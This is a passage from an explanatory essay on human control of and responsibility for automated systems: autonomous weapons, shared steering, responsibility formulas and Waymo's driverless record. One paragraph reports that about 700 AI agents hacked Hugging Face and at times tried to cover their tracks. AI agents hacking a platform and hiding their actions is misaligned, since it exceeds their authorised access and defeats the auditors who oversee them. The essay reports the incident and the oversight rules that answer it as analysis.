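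The theory has two weak points. First, people have conflicting reasons. The woman may want to overtake, for example, while the people who live beside the road want slower traffic. Calvert describes a scale that runs from "proximal" reasons, such as a driver's, to "distal" ones, such as a society's values, but this scale doesn't settle which reasons should take priority. Second, the tracing condition requires only one person who understands, and that person could be an engineer far from the car. A car could therefore be under meaningful human control without the woman being responsible for anything it does. The theory supports the claim that some human stays responsible throughout, but not the stronger claim that the user does.

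Others complain that the idea is too vague to apply. Calvert quotes Merel Ekelhof's warning that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the conditions in which people must apply them. Ekelhof suggests looking at the whole chain of military decisions, because many people exercise control over an attack without any direct link to the weapon.

### A weapon that nobody can call back

The view is hardest to defend for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who operates one may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where.

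Suppose a commander launches a weapon at 02:00 to find and destroy military radars. She sets the type of target, an area of 100 square kilometres and a time limit of 90 minutes. She has no radio link to the weapon after launch. At 02:30 a convoy of refugees stops beside a radar, and at 02:40 the weapon destroys the radar and kills many of the refugees.

She has three main duties under the law of armed conflict. She must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian buildings from military targets. She must not attack if she expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. She must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. At 02:00 she has to apply these rules to everything the weapon might find in the next ninety minutes, whereas in an ordinary attack she or her subordinates would apply them to a particular target.

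The hardest rule for her to satisfy is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined but the United States has not ratified. It requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. After launch, she can't find out either of these things, and she can't cancel the attack. On one reading, she has broken no rule, because the duty applies only to what people can see and do. On a stricter reading, she should have chosen a weapon she could recall, because taking precautions includes choosing the means of attack.

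Defenders of such weapons point out that nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But a shell lands within a minute or two at a place someone chose, so there is little time for the situation to change. Suppose, for illustration, that groups of civilians come near a radar in the area at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one group arrives within *t* hours of launch is 1 − e^(−t/10).

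| Time during which the weapon can attack | Chance that civilians arrive |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.3% |
| 90 minutes | 14% |
| 24 hours | 91% |

A commander who checks the area before launching a weapon that operates for two minutes knows nearly everything she needs to. If the weapon operates for twenty-four hours, she knows that her information will probably go out of date. Limits on area and duration therefore provide much of the control that supervision provides elsewhere. When those limits are tight, it is reasonable to hold her responsible for the whole attack, because she could foresee most of what might happen. If she launches with loose limits, she is responsible for taking the risk of outcomes she could not foresee.

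The numbers don't include mistakes by the weapon itself, such as taking a school's weather mast for a radar. Anews reports that the Red Cross has warned that the effects of these weapons are difficult to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians. If the commander doesn't understand how the weapon recognises a radar, she fails the tracing condition. The makers might understand it, but they don't know the valley, so there may be nobody who has both kinds of knowledge.

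She may also escape criminal liability. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or at least recklessness, and she may have had none of these. Her state would still have to answer for any violation by its forces, but no individual would go to prison. Campaigners, including Human Rights Watch in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), call this an erosion of accountability. The problem isn't entirely new, since soldiers have always killed civilians they had no reason to think were there. The worry is that deaths without a culprit would become routine if armies relied on weapons whose mistakes nobody could foresee.

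Calvert reports broad agreement on some basic requirements that Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out in 2016, including predictable technology, accurate information for the user, and the potential for timely human intervention. The radar weapon does not allow timely intervention, however carefully the commander sets its limits. Anyone who accepts that requirement has to reject the third version of the view, at least for weapons.

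### Where the rules on weapons stand

States have not agreed on any of this. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, the countries that belong to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

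Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Red Cross regretted the outcome, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before.

For now the commander is still under the same general law, and no treaty sets a maximum area or duration. The Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under such rules her radar weapon would probably be legal, with limits on its use, if its behaviour were predictable.

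### Keeping the power to step in

In fields other than weapons, supporters of the view mostly defend people's right to override the system. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer fourteen rules of thumb for designing machines that work alongside people. One, "Defer to People", is based on the claim that people are always responsible for a system's outcomes, even while the automation is in control. The authors infer from this that users must be able to take full control.

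Their example is the Boeing 737 Max. Its software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to regain control, and two crashes killed 346 people. They think an override button is only part of the answer, because automation can also sway a person's judgment until she no longer wants to override it. Designers should therefore help users break away from wrong advice.

Jalaeian and colleagues take a person's responsibility as given and tell designers to raise her ability to match. The rule that responsibility should not exceed ability does the reverse, limiting her responsibility to the ability she has. The two approaches agree if the designers succeed. If they fail, as Boeing's did, the pilots are excused under the rule but still responsible, under Jalaeian and colleagues' approach, for a crash they tried hard to prevent. That is hard to accept as a claim about blame, although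 the approach makes sense as an instruction to engineers.

Under another of the fourteen rules, which partly addresses this, people should have the time and ability to monitor the automation and intervene, and the task should be one they could manage, if necessary, without relying fully on the machine. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that otherwise people will be held responsible for actions they could not control. A family doctor who can't read retinal images could never meet this standard when using software that diagnoses from them, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid some of the most useful autonomous systems.

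The evidence for the rules is thin. Jalaeian and colleagues drew on 120 articles and revised the rules after two rounds of feedback. Eight practitioners used a first version to assess five designs, and then thirteen others each used a revised version to assess two technologies. The feedback improved the wording and usability of the rules but couldn't establish whether following them prevents accidents. The researchers call for tests in practice.

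Microsoft applied a similar idea to AI models in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026. The draft's overriding aim is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that the draft also rejects legal personhood for AI, which fits the argument that responsibility must ultimately rest with people.

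Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) lists Microsoft's Human Control Requirements, which apply to a model while it works. The model must respect any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It must stay within its authorised scope, use only the access it needs, and stop working when its authorisation expires. It must not set its own goals or hide traces of its actions from human auditors. The companies that deploy the model and the people who use it can change much of its behaviour, but they can't switch off these requirements.

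Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* says that a model should fail a task if finishing it would break a rule. This matters for someone who leaves an agent running overnight, because she has the authority to stop it at any time but can't notice that she should while she is asleep. A model that reliably stops at its limits doesn't depend on her noticing. She still has to choose good limits, which is hard with software. For example, if authorisation to move a company's records expires at six in the morning, a model that stops on time may leave half of them in the old system.

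The ban on hiding traces supports the tracing condition, because an investigator needs a record to find the human decisions behind a harm. The right to override a system is also of little use if the system conceals what it is doing. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the matter was urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 and at times tried to cover their tracks.

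Microsoft had not trained any model on the draft at the time of publication. The company planned to revise the text by the end of 2026, after a six-week consultation, and to start using it to develop models in 2027. The draft is therefore evidence of what one large company thinks human control requires, but not of whether training can make models obey it.

### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to this view is that it produces scapegoats. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

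Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a panel light led operators to believe that a stuck-open valve had closed. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude stalled the aircraft. In both cases the operators made serious mistakes, but designers had put them in a position where such mistakes were likely. Much of the public criticism fell on the operators.

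The objection is strongest against the first two versions of the view. A company can tell a driver to supervise constantly, knowing that people's attention drifts, and then blame her when hers does. It can also give her an override that she has no realistic chance of using in time. In both cases, the company has a financial incentive to keep her formally responsible, though experiments would have to show how far observers really do blame the nearest person. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who want humans to stay responsible, also insist that nobody should treat them as scapegoats.

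Supporters of the third version reply that responsibility for starting an activity differs from responsibility for each action within it. The farmer is responsible for lighting a fire in a strong wind, but not for the path of every spark. The commander is responsible for her choice of weapon, target type, area and duration. If the weapon mistakes a weather mast for a radar, she is responsible for that only if she knew, or should have found out, that such mistakes were likely. Otherwise, the question is whether the people who built, tested and approved the weapon are responsible.

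This reply seems right, and it respects the ability rule, because the commander was fully able to decide well when she made the decision. But it means that she remains responsible throughout the attack only in the sense that her decision at the start remains hers. For harm that no careful commander could have foreseen, supporters must either find someone else to hold responsible or accept that nobody is.

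The reply also brings this view close to the one on which responsibility moves with control. The woman is not to blame on either view when her car misreads a stationary lorry on a clear day. The views differ when she makes a legal but foolish choice to turn the feature on. Suppose she does so in heavy rain, after seeing it drive badly in the same conditions the day before, and the car speeds through a flooded stretch and spins. If the feature was working within its authorised conditions, she is immune from prosecution under British law for the way the car drove. She still deserves some of the blame on the third version, because she had good reason to expect trouble and turned the feature on anyway.

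Most drivers will have no such warning. The commander chooses the limits of the activity, whereas the driver presses a button when a light shows that the feature is available. The company has already chosen the roads, speeds and weather in which the feature can be used. A person who decides less at the start has less to answer for afterwards.

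## The view that control should be shared and responsibility divided by degree

Some engineers think the woman on the motorway should keep her hands on the wheel while a motor also turns it, so that she and the car steer together for the whole journey. She would have to give up her book, but she would never have to take over suddenly from a system she had stopped watching. If she and the car both control the steering, it seems natural to divide responsibility according to how much each contributes.

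### How a person and a motor steer together

In haptic (touch-based) shared control, the person and the machine both apply force to the same steering wheel or pedal, and each can sense the other's force. In a car, the software calculates a steering angle and a motor pulls the wheel towards it. If the driver agrees, she relaxes and lets the wheel turn. If she disagrees, she can take more authority by stiffening her arms and pushing back, without pressing a button. The wheel settles somewhere between the software's angle and hers, and the car follows the wheel.

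*Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) models the wheel as subject to three torques, or turning forces, which come from the driver's hand, the motor and the road. Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi (2020), in *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm*, treat the driver's arms and the motor rather like two springs, each pulling the wheel towards a different angle. In a simplified version that leaves out the road, the two pulls balance once the wheel stops moving:

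K_d(θ_d − θ) + K_m(θ_m − θ) = 0

Here θ is the actual angle of the wheel, θ_d is the angle the driver wants and θ_m is the angle the motor wants. K_d and K_m are their stiffnesses, meaning how hard each pulls for every degree the wheel is away from the angle it wants. Solving for θ gives a weighted average:

θ = (K_d θ_d + K_m θ_m) / (K_d + K_m)

Suppose a load has fallen onto the road. The driver tries to steer 10° left to pass it, but the software's target is 10° right. If her arms are three times as stiff as the motor, the wheel settles at 5° left. If she relaxes until her arms are a twentieth as stiff as the motor, it settles at about 9° right. If the two are equally stiff, the wheel points straight ahead and the car hits the load, although steering either way might have avoided it.

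Izadi and colleagues found this kind of stalemate in a computer simulation where the motor's stiffness was fixed. They propose a motor that softens when its steering conflicts with the driver's, but only partly, because the driver or the motor has to supply enough torque for a safe manoeuvre. They had not yet tried this design on human drivers. A simpler safeguard is to cap the motor's torque. In the experiment in *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020), the equipment could produce 70 newton-metres, but the designers limited the guidance to 5 so that the driver could always override it by pushing harder.

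Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give a more general rule for combining two inputs:

final input = λ × driver's input + (1 − λ) × machine's input

The weight λ is 1 in manual driving and 0 in full automation. In the spring example, λ is the driver's share of the total stiffness, so it changes whenever she tightens or loosens her grip. When the driver and the automation trade control, λ jumps from 1 to 0 and back.

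Some systems mix the driver's and the software's inputs electronically, with weights the driver can't change by pushing harder. Koerten, Abbink and Zgonnikov (2022), in *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams*, warn that if the driver's share is fixed at half and she stamps on the brake while the software does nothing, she gets only half the braking she wants.

### The Delft debate

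For about ten years, Joost de Winter, Sebastiaan Petermeijer and David Abbink debated sharing and trading control in front of students, and de Winter and colleagues later wrote up the arguments. Their account starts with six pitfalls of automation, which researchers have mostly studied in systems that trade control. Abbink argues that sharing control remedies most of these pitfalls, but de Winter disagrees.

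| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Abbink on sharing | De Winter's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of awareness | The person loses track of the traffic or of what the system is doing | She feels the system's intentions through the wheel | The forces can be too faint to tell her whether the system is on |
| Deskilling | Skills fade without practice | She keeps practising | Physical guidance can hinder learning |
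| Unbalanced workload | Long boredom, then sudden overload | The work stays more even | Reminders to hold the wheel add work |
| Behavioural adaptation | People take more risks because they feel safer | This still happens, but designers can counter it | Drivers went faster with shared steering |
| Misuse | People trust the system too much | She can't let go of the wheel | Serious crashes are rare and lead to improvements |
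| Disuse | People switch off a useful system | She can correct it without switching it off | A wheel that pushes back is annoying too |

The evidence for some of these pitfalls is thin. Hardly anyone has run a controlled experiment on whether automation erodes skills, because one group would have to use automation for months while another went without. The closest evidence that de Winter and colleagues discuss is a 1958 laboratory study in which people learned to keep a model plane on target. After a break of one or two years they did worse, but they recovered in about 15 minutes. That would be quick enough for a pilot in the middle of a long flight, but too slow for a driver who has ten seconds to take over.

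Abbink blames the pitfalls on the decision to trade control rather than on automation itself. He says trading control works in aviation because airlines select and train pilots, put two of them in the cockpit, and usually give them more time to react. Drivers are mostly amateurs, and the road can become dangerous in a second or two. Abbink compares good shared control to riding a horse, where rider and animal learn each other's limits by touch. He thinks drivers should stay physically involved as long as they are responsible for catching the system's failures.

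De Winter replies that horse riding is difficult and dangerous, and that shared control improves driving only slightly. On a narrow simulated road, drivers strayed an average of 8.7 cm from the middle of the lane when steering by hand and 7.4 cm with shared steering. They also drove faster with shared steering, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which could easily cancel the benefit. If the aim is to stay in the middle of the lane, a machine can do that better alone.

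De Winter's strongest evidence comes from a simulator study of emergencies that Akshay Bhardwaj and colleagues published in 2020. When the automated steering worked, it avoided a pedestrian, and when it failed, it could steer into oncoming traffic. De Winter used the results to calculate how many collisions to expect in 1,000 emergencies if the automation worked in 99% of them. His estimates were 10 collisions if the car steered alone, 55 if it shared control and guided the driver strongly, and 228 if it guided the driver weakly. He says the car would do better alone even if the automation failed a quarter of the time.

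Abbink wants to leave emergency systems out of the comparison, because they act faster than any person could and no sensible driver relies on them to handle ordinary traffic. De Winter thinks this excludes the cases where shared control does worse. Both are partly right. The numbers provide good evidence for letting a car brake or swerve by itself at the last moment, but little evidence about an hour of ordinary driving in which a person has to notice an occasional failure.

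Petermeijer accuses both of choosing convenient evidence. He says there is little proof that holding the wheel keeps drivers' attention on the road, and that they might hold it while thinking about something else. He also thinks de Winter is wrong to argue for automation because humans cause nearly all accidents, since the law makes the driver responsible for almost everything a working car does.

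He proposes choosing between trading and sharing control according to how complex the environment is. In a simple environment, the system can detect that it is nearing its limits and warn the driver early, so trading works well. In a moderately complex one, the system may fail without warning, so sharing works better because a driver who is already steering with it can correct it faster. In a very complex one, such as a crowded city centre, even sharing may fail and the person may have to drive alone. Better software would make trading safe in more environments.

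All three accept this, but the graph used to illustrate it is hypothetical and isn't based on measurements. The graph also presents complexity as a property of the road, although much of it depends on the software. In 2022, Abbink expected city traffic to need human drivers for a long time, but driverless taxis now work there.

### Experiments that compare sharing and trading

Few studies have compared shared control with automation side by side. In an often-cited 2008 study by Flemisch and colleagues, a simulated sensor failed without warning just before a curve. The drivers sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while all those using automation left the road. De Winter objects that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is very unlikely. That is a reason not to use the result to estimate crash rates, but the result still shows what can happen when drivers expect the car to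 steer.

Koerten and colleagues tested shared control of the accelerator instead of the steering wheel. Twenty-four people drove around a simulated ring road with 20 other cars, starting in a traffic jam. Each drove for eight minutes with ordinary pedals, eight with a haptic pedal and eight with automated pedals, when they only had to steer and watch. The software made the haptic pedal stiffer to prompt the driver to slow down and softer to prompt the driver to speed up. The researchers had also tried haptic feedback on the brake, but participants in a pilot study said it made them feel unsafe.

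Automation performed best in normal operation. It cleared the jam every time, while two of the 24 drivers failed with the haptic pedal and nine failed under manual control. The software then stopped detecting the car in front, without warning. Five drivers crashed with the automated pedals and none crashed with the haptic pedal. This difference was not statistically significant, but drivers with the haptic pedal kept a significantly larger gap.

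The haptic system had this advantage partly because it could do so little. When it failed, the pedal became easier to press, whereas the automated pedal pressed itself down. Giving a system less power limits the harm its errors can do, but also limits how much it can help. The speeds were also very low, at most about 25 km/h.

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compared shared control with two ways of trading control. Eleven people steered a simulated vehicle at 36 km/h past ten obstacles per run, two of them invisible to the driver and two others invisible to the software. Under "Autopilot", the driver pressed a button to take control or give it back. Under "Active Safety", the software took control when it predicted a collision.

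| Obstacles | Haptic sharing | Autopilot | Active Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to both (198) | 1 hit | 5 hits | 3 hits |
| Invisible to the driver (66) | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| Invisible to the software (66) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All (330) | 6 | 10 | 22 |

Every combination did better than a person or machine alone, since either alone would have hit the 20% of obstacles it couldn't detect. Sharing had the fewest collisions, but the overall difference between the three schemes was not statistically significant. The data do show that Active Safety did worse when the driver couldn't see the obstacle.

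Two results count against the usual case for sharing. When the software missed an obstacle, which is when sharing should help most, drivers who shared control hit two and those with a button hit one. Neither the people nor the software hit any visible obstacles when driving alone, but together they hit nine. Combining two competent drivers can produce mistakes that neither would make alone, as in the example of the fallen load. The runs lasted only about 90 seconds, and the drivers knew the software would miss some obstacles, so they had little chance to become bored or complacent.

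De Winter and colleagues also describe a 2022 study on a real test track, where a car followed a path uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Drivers who traded control switched the automation off when they took over. Those who shared control could correct the path while leaving the automation on, though the wheel pushed against them, and they preferred sharing.

### Calculating the human share

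If control comes in degrees, it should be possible to measure how much of it a person has. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human share of causal responsibility as:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the final action, such as braking or not braking. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them and Yₛ is the action it selects. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability p of each possible outcome by log₂ p, adds the results and reverses the sign. The vertical bar means "given", so the top of the fraction is the uncertainty that remains about the action once one knows everything the machine measured, concluded and selected. In the model, this remaining uncertainty comes only from the person, and dividing it by the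 total uncertainty gives her share.

For a system that gives an alert and leaves the decision to a person, the formula reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X), where Y is the alert and X is her choice. Suppose a car warns a driver about obstacles, and over 100 occasions she behaves as follows:

| | She brakes | She doesn't brake |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 5 |
| No alert | 5 | 45 |

She brakes half the time, so if we don't know whether the alert sounded, the uncertainty about her choice, H(X), is 1 bit. Once we know whether the alert sounded, we can predict her choice nine times out of ten. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so her share is 47%. If she followed the system 99 times out of 100, her share would fall to about 8%.

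The human share of control is 1 in fully manual driving, where the machine has no effect on the action, and 0 in full automation, where the machine determines the action. Shared control covers the values in between. A clean switch of control is therefore a limiting case, in which the share drops from 1 to 0 at the handover and returns to 1 at the handback.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies possible targets and leaves the final decision to a human operator. They assume that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. Her share of the responsibility falls as the machine gets better at telling targets from other objects. With the values they chose, it drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as she is by a standard measure of detection. Although she makes every final decision, she adds little to what the machine has already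 determined. If she and the designers disagree about how bad different mistakes are, she relies on the machine less and her share goes up.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports an experiment with six groups in which participants' actual shares of responsibility were mostly close to those the model predicted. The large differences occurred when people who were bad at the task used a much better system. Participants' own ratings of their responsibility also depended on the predicted share.

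### Why a causal share cannot settle blame

The formula measures how far the machine's output fails to predict the person's action, not how well she used her control. A driver who ignores every alert and tosses a coin to decide whether to brake has a share of 100%. If she instead deliberately does the opposite of what every alert suggests, her share is zero, because the alerts predict her behaviour perfectly. When a driver and the system are both excellent, they nearly always agree, so her share is close to zero even though she would have braked without any help.

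The share is also an average over many events. It can help a designer judge whether a human operator will make any real difference, but it can't be used to divide responsibility for a particular crash. If the driver in the example ignores a correct alert and hits somebody, it makes no sense to call her 47% responsible for that collision.

Douer and Meyer add role responsibility, the duties that go with a person's job, to the causal, legal and moral senses of responsibility. On their measure, the Chinese driver who slept in the passenger seat had a share of the driving close to zero, but watching the road was still his duty, so his low share was part of what he had done wrong. Someone who grabs the wheel to avoid hitting a child may have a share close to 1 and deserve no blame.

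The formula also leaves open whether the maker, owner or insurer should bear the machine's share. In the case of the fallen load, each party's steering plan was reasonable, and the fault lay in how the car combined them. An even split of the torque is no reason to make the driver pay half. The designer chose the motor's stiffness, so it seems more natural to hold the designer responsible.

Civil courts sometimes divide fault by degree under the doctrine of comparative responsibility, to which Douer and Meyer compare their idea. A judge can order one party to pay 70% of the damages and another 30%, based on how badly each behaved and what each caused. Criminal law has no obvious equivalent, since a driver can receive a lighter sentence but can't be 30% guilty of dangerous driving. Dividing responsibility also gives up the main practical advantage of Britain's single transfer point, which is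 ease of proof.

### What drivers feel when they share

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, asked drivers how much control and responsibility they felt. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, mostly from a university, wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-way rural road. The car kept to 50 km/h and participants could only steer. Each drove once by hand, four times with shared steering and four times with traded steering, in which a push on the wheel gave them full control until they relaxed. In every automated run, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without alerting the driver. The researchers had told participants that such failures could happen and that they had to intervene.

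Drivers who shared control reacted faster, used less peak force and kept a larger safety margin, measured as the time left before a collision. They also intervened more often. The researchers detected reactions and interventions differently under the two arrangements, so those comparisons are less certain than the safety margin comparison.

In an exploratory analysis, drivers rated sharing higher for control, safety, trust and understanding what the car was doing. But their ratings of responsibility were high under both arrangements and did not differ significantly. This doesn't fit a simple version of the view, in which people feel less responsible whenever they steer less. The researchers had told the drivers beforehand that they were fully responsible, which may have affected their ratings of responsibility more than the forces on the wheel did.

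One participant said they felt less responsible in shared control when the wheel forced a movement, and another said they felt less responsible in traded control when they were not steering at all. A system that dominates a driver can therefore weaken their sense of responsibility, as can one that leaves them with nothing to do.

Drivers' sense of control was also a poor measure of their actual control. Contrary to what George and colleagues expected, drivers reported more control on runs where they had reacted more slowly, possibly because late reactions require bigger movements, which people notice more. A carmaker therefore could not show that drivers have enough control just by asking them. The experiment used simple versions of both arrangements, without takeover warnings, and the researchers present the results more as a test of their method than as an assessment of shared control.

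### When the system needs no help

Abbink thinks trading control, rather than sharing it, is the best arrangement once a system is reliable enough for the carmaker to accept responsibility while it is on. His dispute with de Winter is therefore mostly about supervised automation, where the driver must catch the system's mistakes. The two largely agree about systems that can drive on the motorway while the driver reads.

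Sharing control has drawbacks even when nothing fails. In the ring-road experiment, automation increased the number of cars that got through, while the haptic pedal did no better than manual driving. Keeping the woman's hands on the wheel would also stop her from reading, which was the point of buying the feature. As the software improves, her share, in Douer and Meyer's sense, shrinks. They warn that someone in her position may be kept in the loop only to satisfy a regulation, with legal liability for outcomes she hardly affects. They see a choice between taking people out of such systems and limiting what the systems can do.

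A supporter of shared control could reply that very reliable automation makes the rare failure worse, because people stop expecting it. De Winter and colleagues mention this as the "lumberjack" effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. But this is at least as good a reason to build a car that can stop safely by itself as to make someone hold the wheel for thousands of uneventful kilometres.

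Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2016 survey of 1,000 people in which most drivers did not want to give up control completely. This is a good reason to offer shared steering, but not to require it.

Sharing control could also help during a handback. Under the gradual handback that Canada and others proposed for the UN rules, the driver's share would rise from 0 to 1 over several seconds instead of all at once. But she would still have to put down her book and understand the traffic in time.

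## The view that the machine should never hand back mid-activity

Shared control avoids the sudden handback by keeping the driver's hands on the wheel. Another way to avoid it is to let the woman on the motorway hand over all the driving, and have the car return it only at a natural stopping point, such as a parking space or a service area. If the car met something it couldn't handle before then, it would have to find a way through or stop safely by itself. Such a feature is Level 4 on SAE's scale and belongs to the class that needs no fallback user under the UN rules.

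The argument for this view starts with what a Level 3 car must already do. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor interviewed for TimesLIVE's article, points out that the car has to detect that it needs help, warn the driver and keep driving until she takes over. He thinks this takes at least six seconds and probably much longer. At 110 km/h, a car covers more than 180 metres in six seconds. The driver should be reading behind the wheel only if the car can handle the problem over that distance and stop if she never takes over, and a car that can do both doesn't depend on her for its safety.

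The human driver may still be useful, because she can drive past the crash scene and get home. But if the car can wait for her safely, she doesn't need to take over quickly. Smith thinks it makes more sense to offer Level 4 in a wide enough range of conditions for people to find it useful.

### Stopping without a driver

In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup for many of the parts. If the power assistance for the brakes fails, she can push the pedal harder, and if the steering motor fails, she can turn the wheel by force. A car that never hands back control needs a second way to brake, a second steering motor, and a separate computer and power supply to run them. It also needs several kinds of sensor, so that it can still detect its surroundings in fog or with a dirty lens.

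Suppose one braking system fails once in every 100,000 hours of driving. Two independent systems would both fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred disables both, because they share a cable or a software error, the car loses all its braking about once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. Duplicating a part is therefore much less effective unless engineers also separate whatever the two copies depend on.

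The backups allow the car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. A car that never hands back control must be able to do this after any failure, including the loss of its main computer. The systems that still work determine how good a stopping place the car can reach.

| Where the car stops | What it must still be able to do | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Next exit or service area | Drive normally for several minutes | Small |
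| Hard shoulder | Change lanes and detect traffic behind and beside it | Fast traffic passing close by |
| Its own lane | Steer and brake for about ten seconds | Traffic approaching from behind |

"Minimal" means only the lowest risk available at the time, which can still be high. Suppose the car has stopped in a live lane, and a van is following a lorry towards it at 110 km/h. The lorry swerves out, and the van driver sees the stationary car 60 metres ahead. If he takes 1.5 seconds to react, he travels 46 metres before braking. Even if he then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, he hits the car at about 98 km/h.

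Stops in slower traffic cause other problems, because a car can come to a complete stop without having reached a safe place. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco. A cyclist also sued the company, claiming that one of its cars had pulled over in a no-stopping zone beside a bike lane and a passenger had opened a door into her path.

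### Waymo's passengers and remote staff

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the main test of this view on public roads. Its passengers have no driving duty, so they can sleep through the trip and don't need to know how to drive. When the software can't reliably determine something, such as whether a lane is closed, it can get an answer from a remote worker, but it continues to steer and brake.

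Britain's Department for Transport similarly says that remote assistants might identify an object or suggest a path, but that their work should not be safety-critical and the automated system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives.

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey sent Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and four other companies 14 questions each about their remote workers. In the resulting report, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said that using these workers raises concerns about safety, privacy and national security. In a letter to the road safety regulator on 31 March, Markey (2026) wrote that the companies had refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. The workers' locations and qualifications varied, as did the companies' standards for connection delay.

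Markey argues that this secrecy casts doubt on how autonomous the cars are. The companies should publish the figures, but frequency alone would not show how much the cars depend on people. A car that requests advice every hour while waiting safely at a junction depends on people less than one that requests it once a month, at speed, and crashes if nobody answers. A more useful figure would be how often a car needed a timely reply to stay safe.

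A remote assistant's wrong reply can also cause harm. According to TechDefused, Markey's report describes a Waymo car in Austin that passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect input. The software was in control, but the assistant's mistake helped cause the violation. The passenger had no part in it, so responsibility lies somewhere among Waymo, its software engineers and the assistant.

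### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
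| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The last human figure is adjusted upward to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, independently reached similar results using data from about 50 million driverless miles. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The results for reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

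If unexpected stops were causing many injuries, those injuries should show up in rear-end crashes. Waymo's advantage is smallest there. Its cars were in 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, where human drivers would have had about 169. That is a reduction of 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at junctions. The totals don't separate out the crashes in which someone hit a stopped Waymo, so they don't show how many of the 88 resulted from its stops, but any such harm was too small to cancel the benefit.

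Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where stopping is most dangerous, so these figures are good evidence for never handing back control in a city but weak evidence for it on a freeway.

### The freeway restriction of November 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Freeway rides resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

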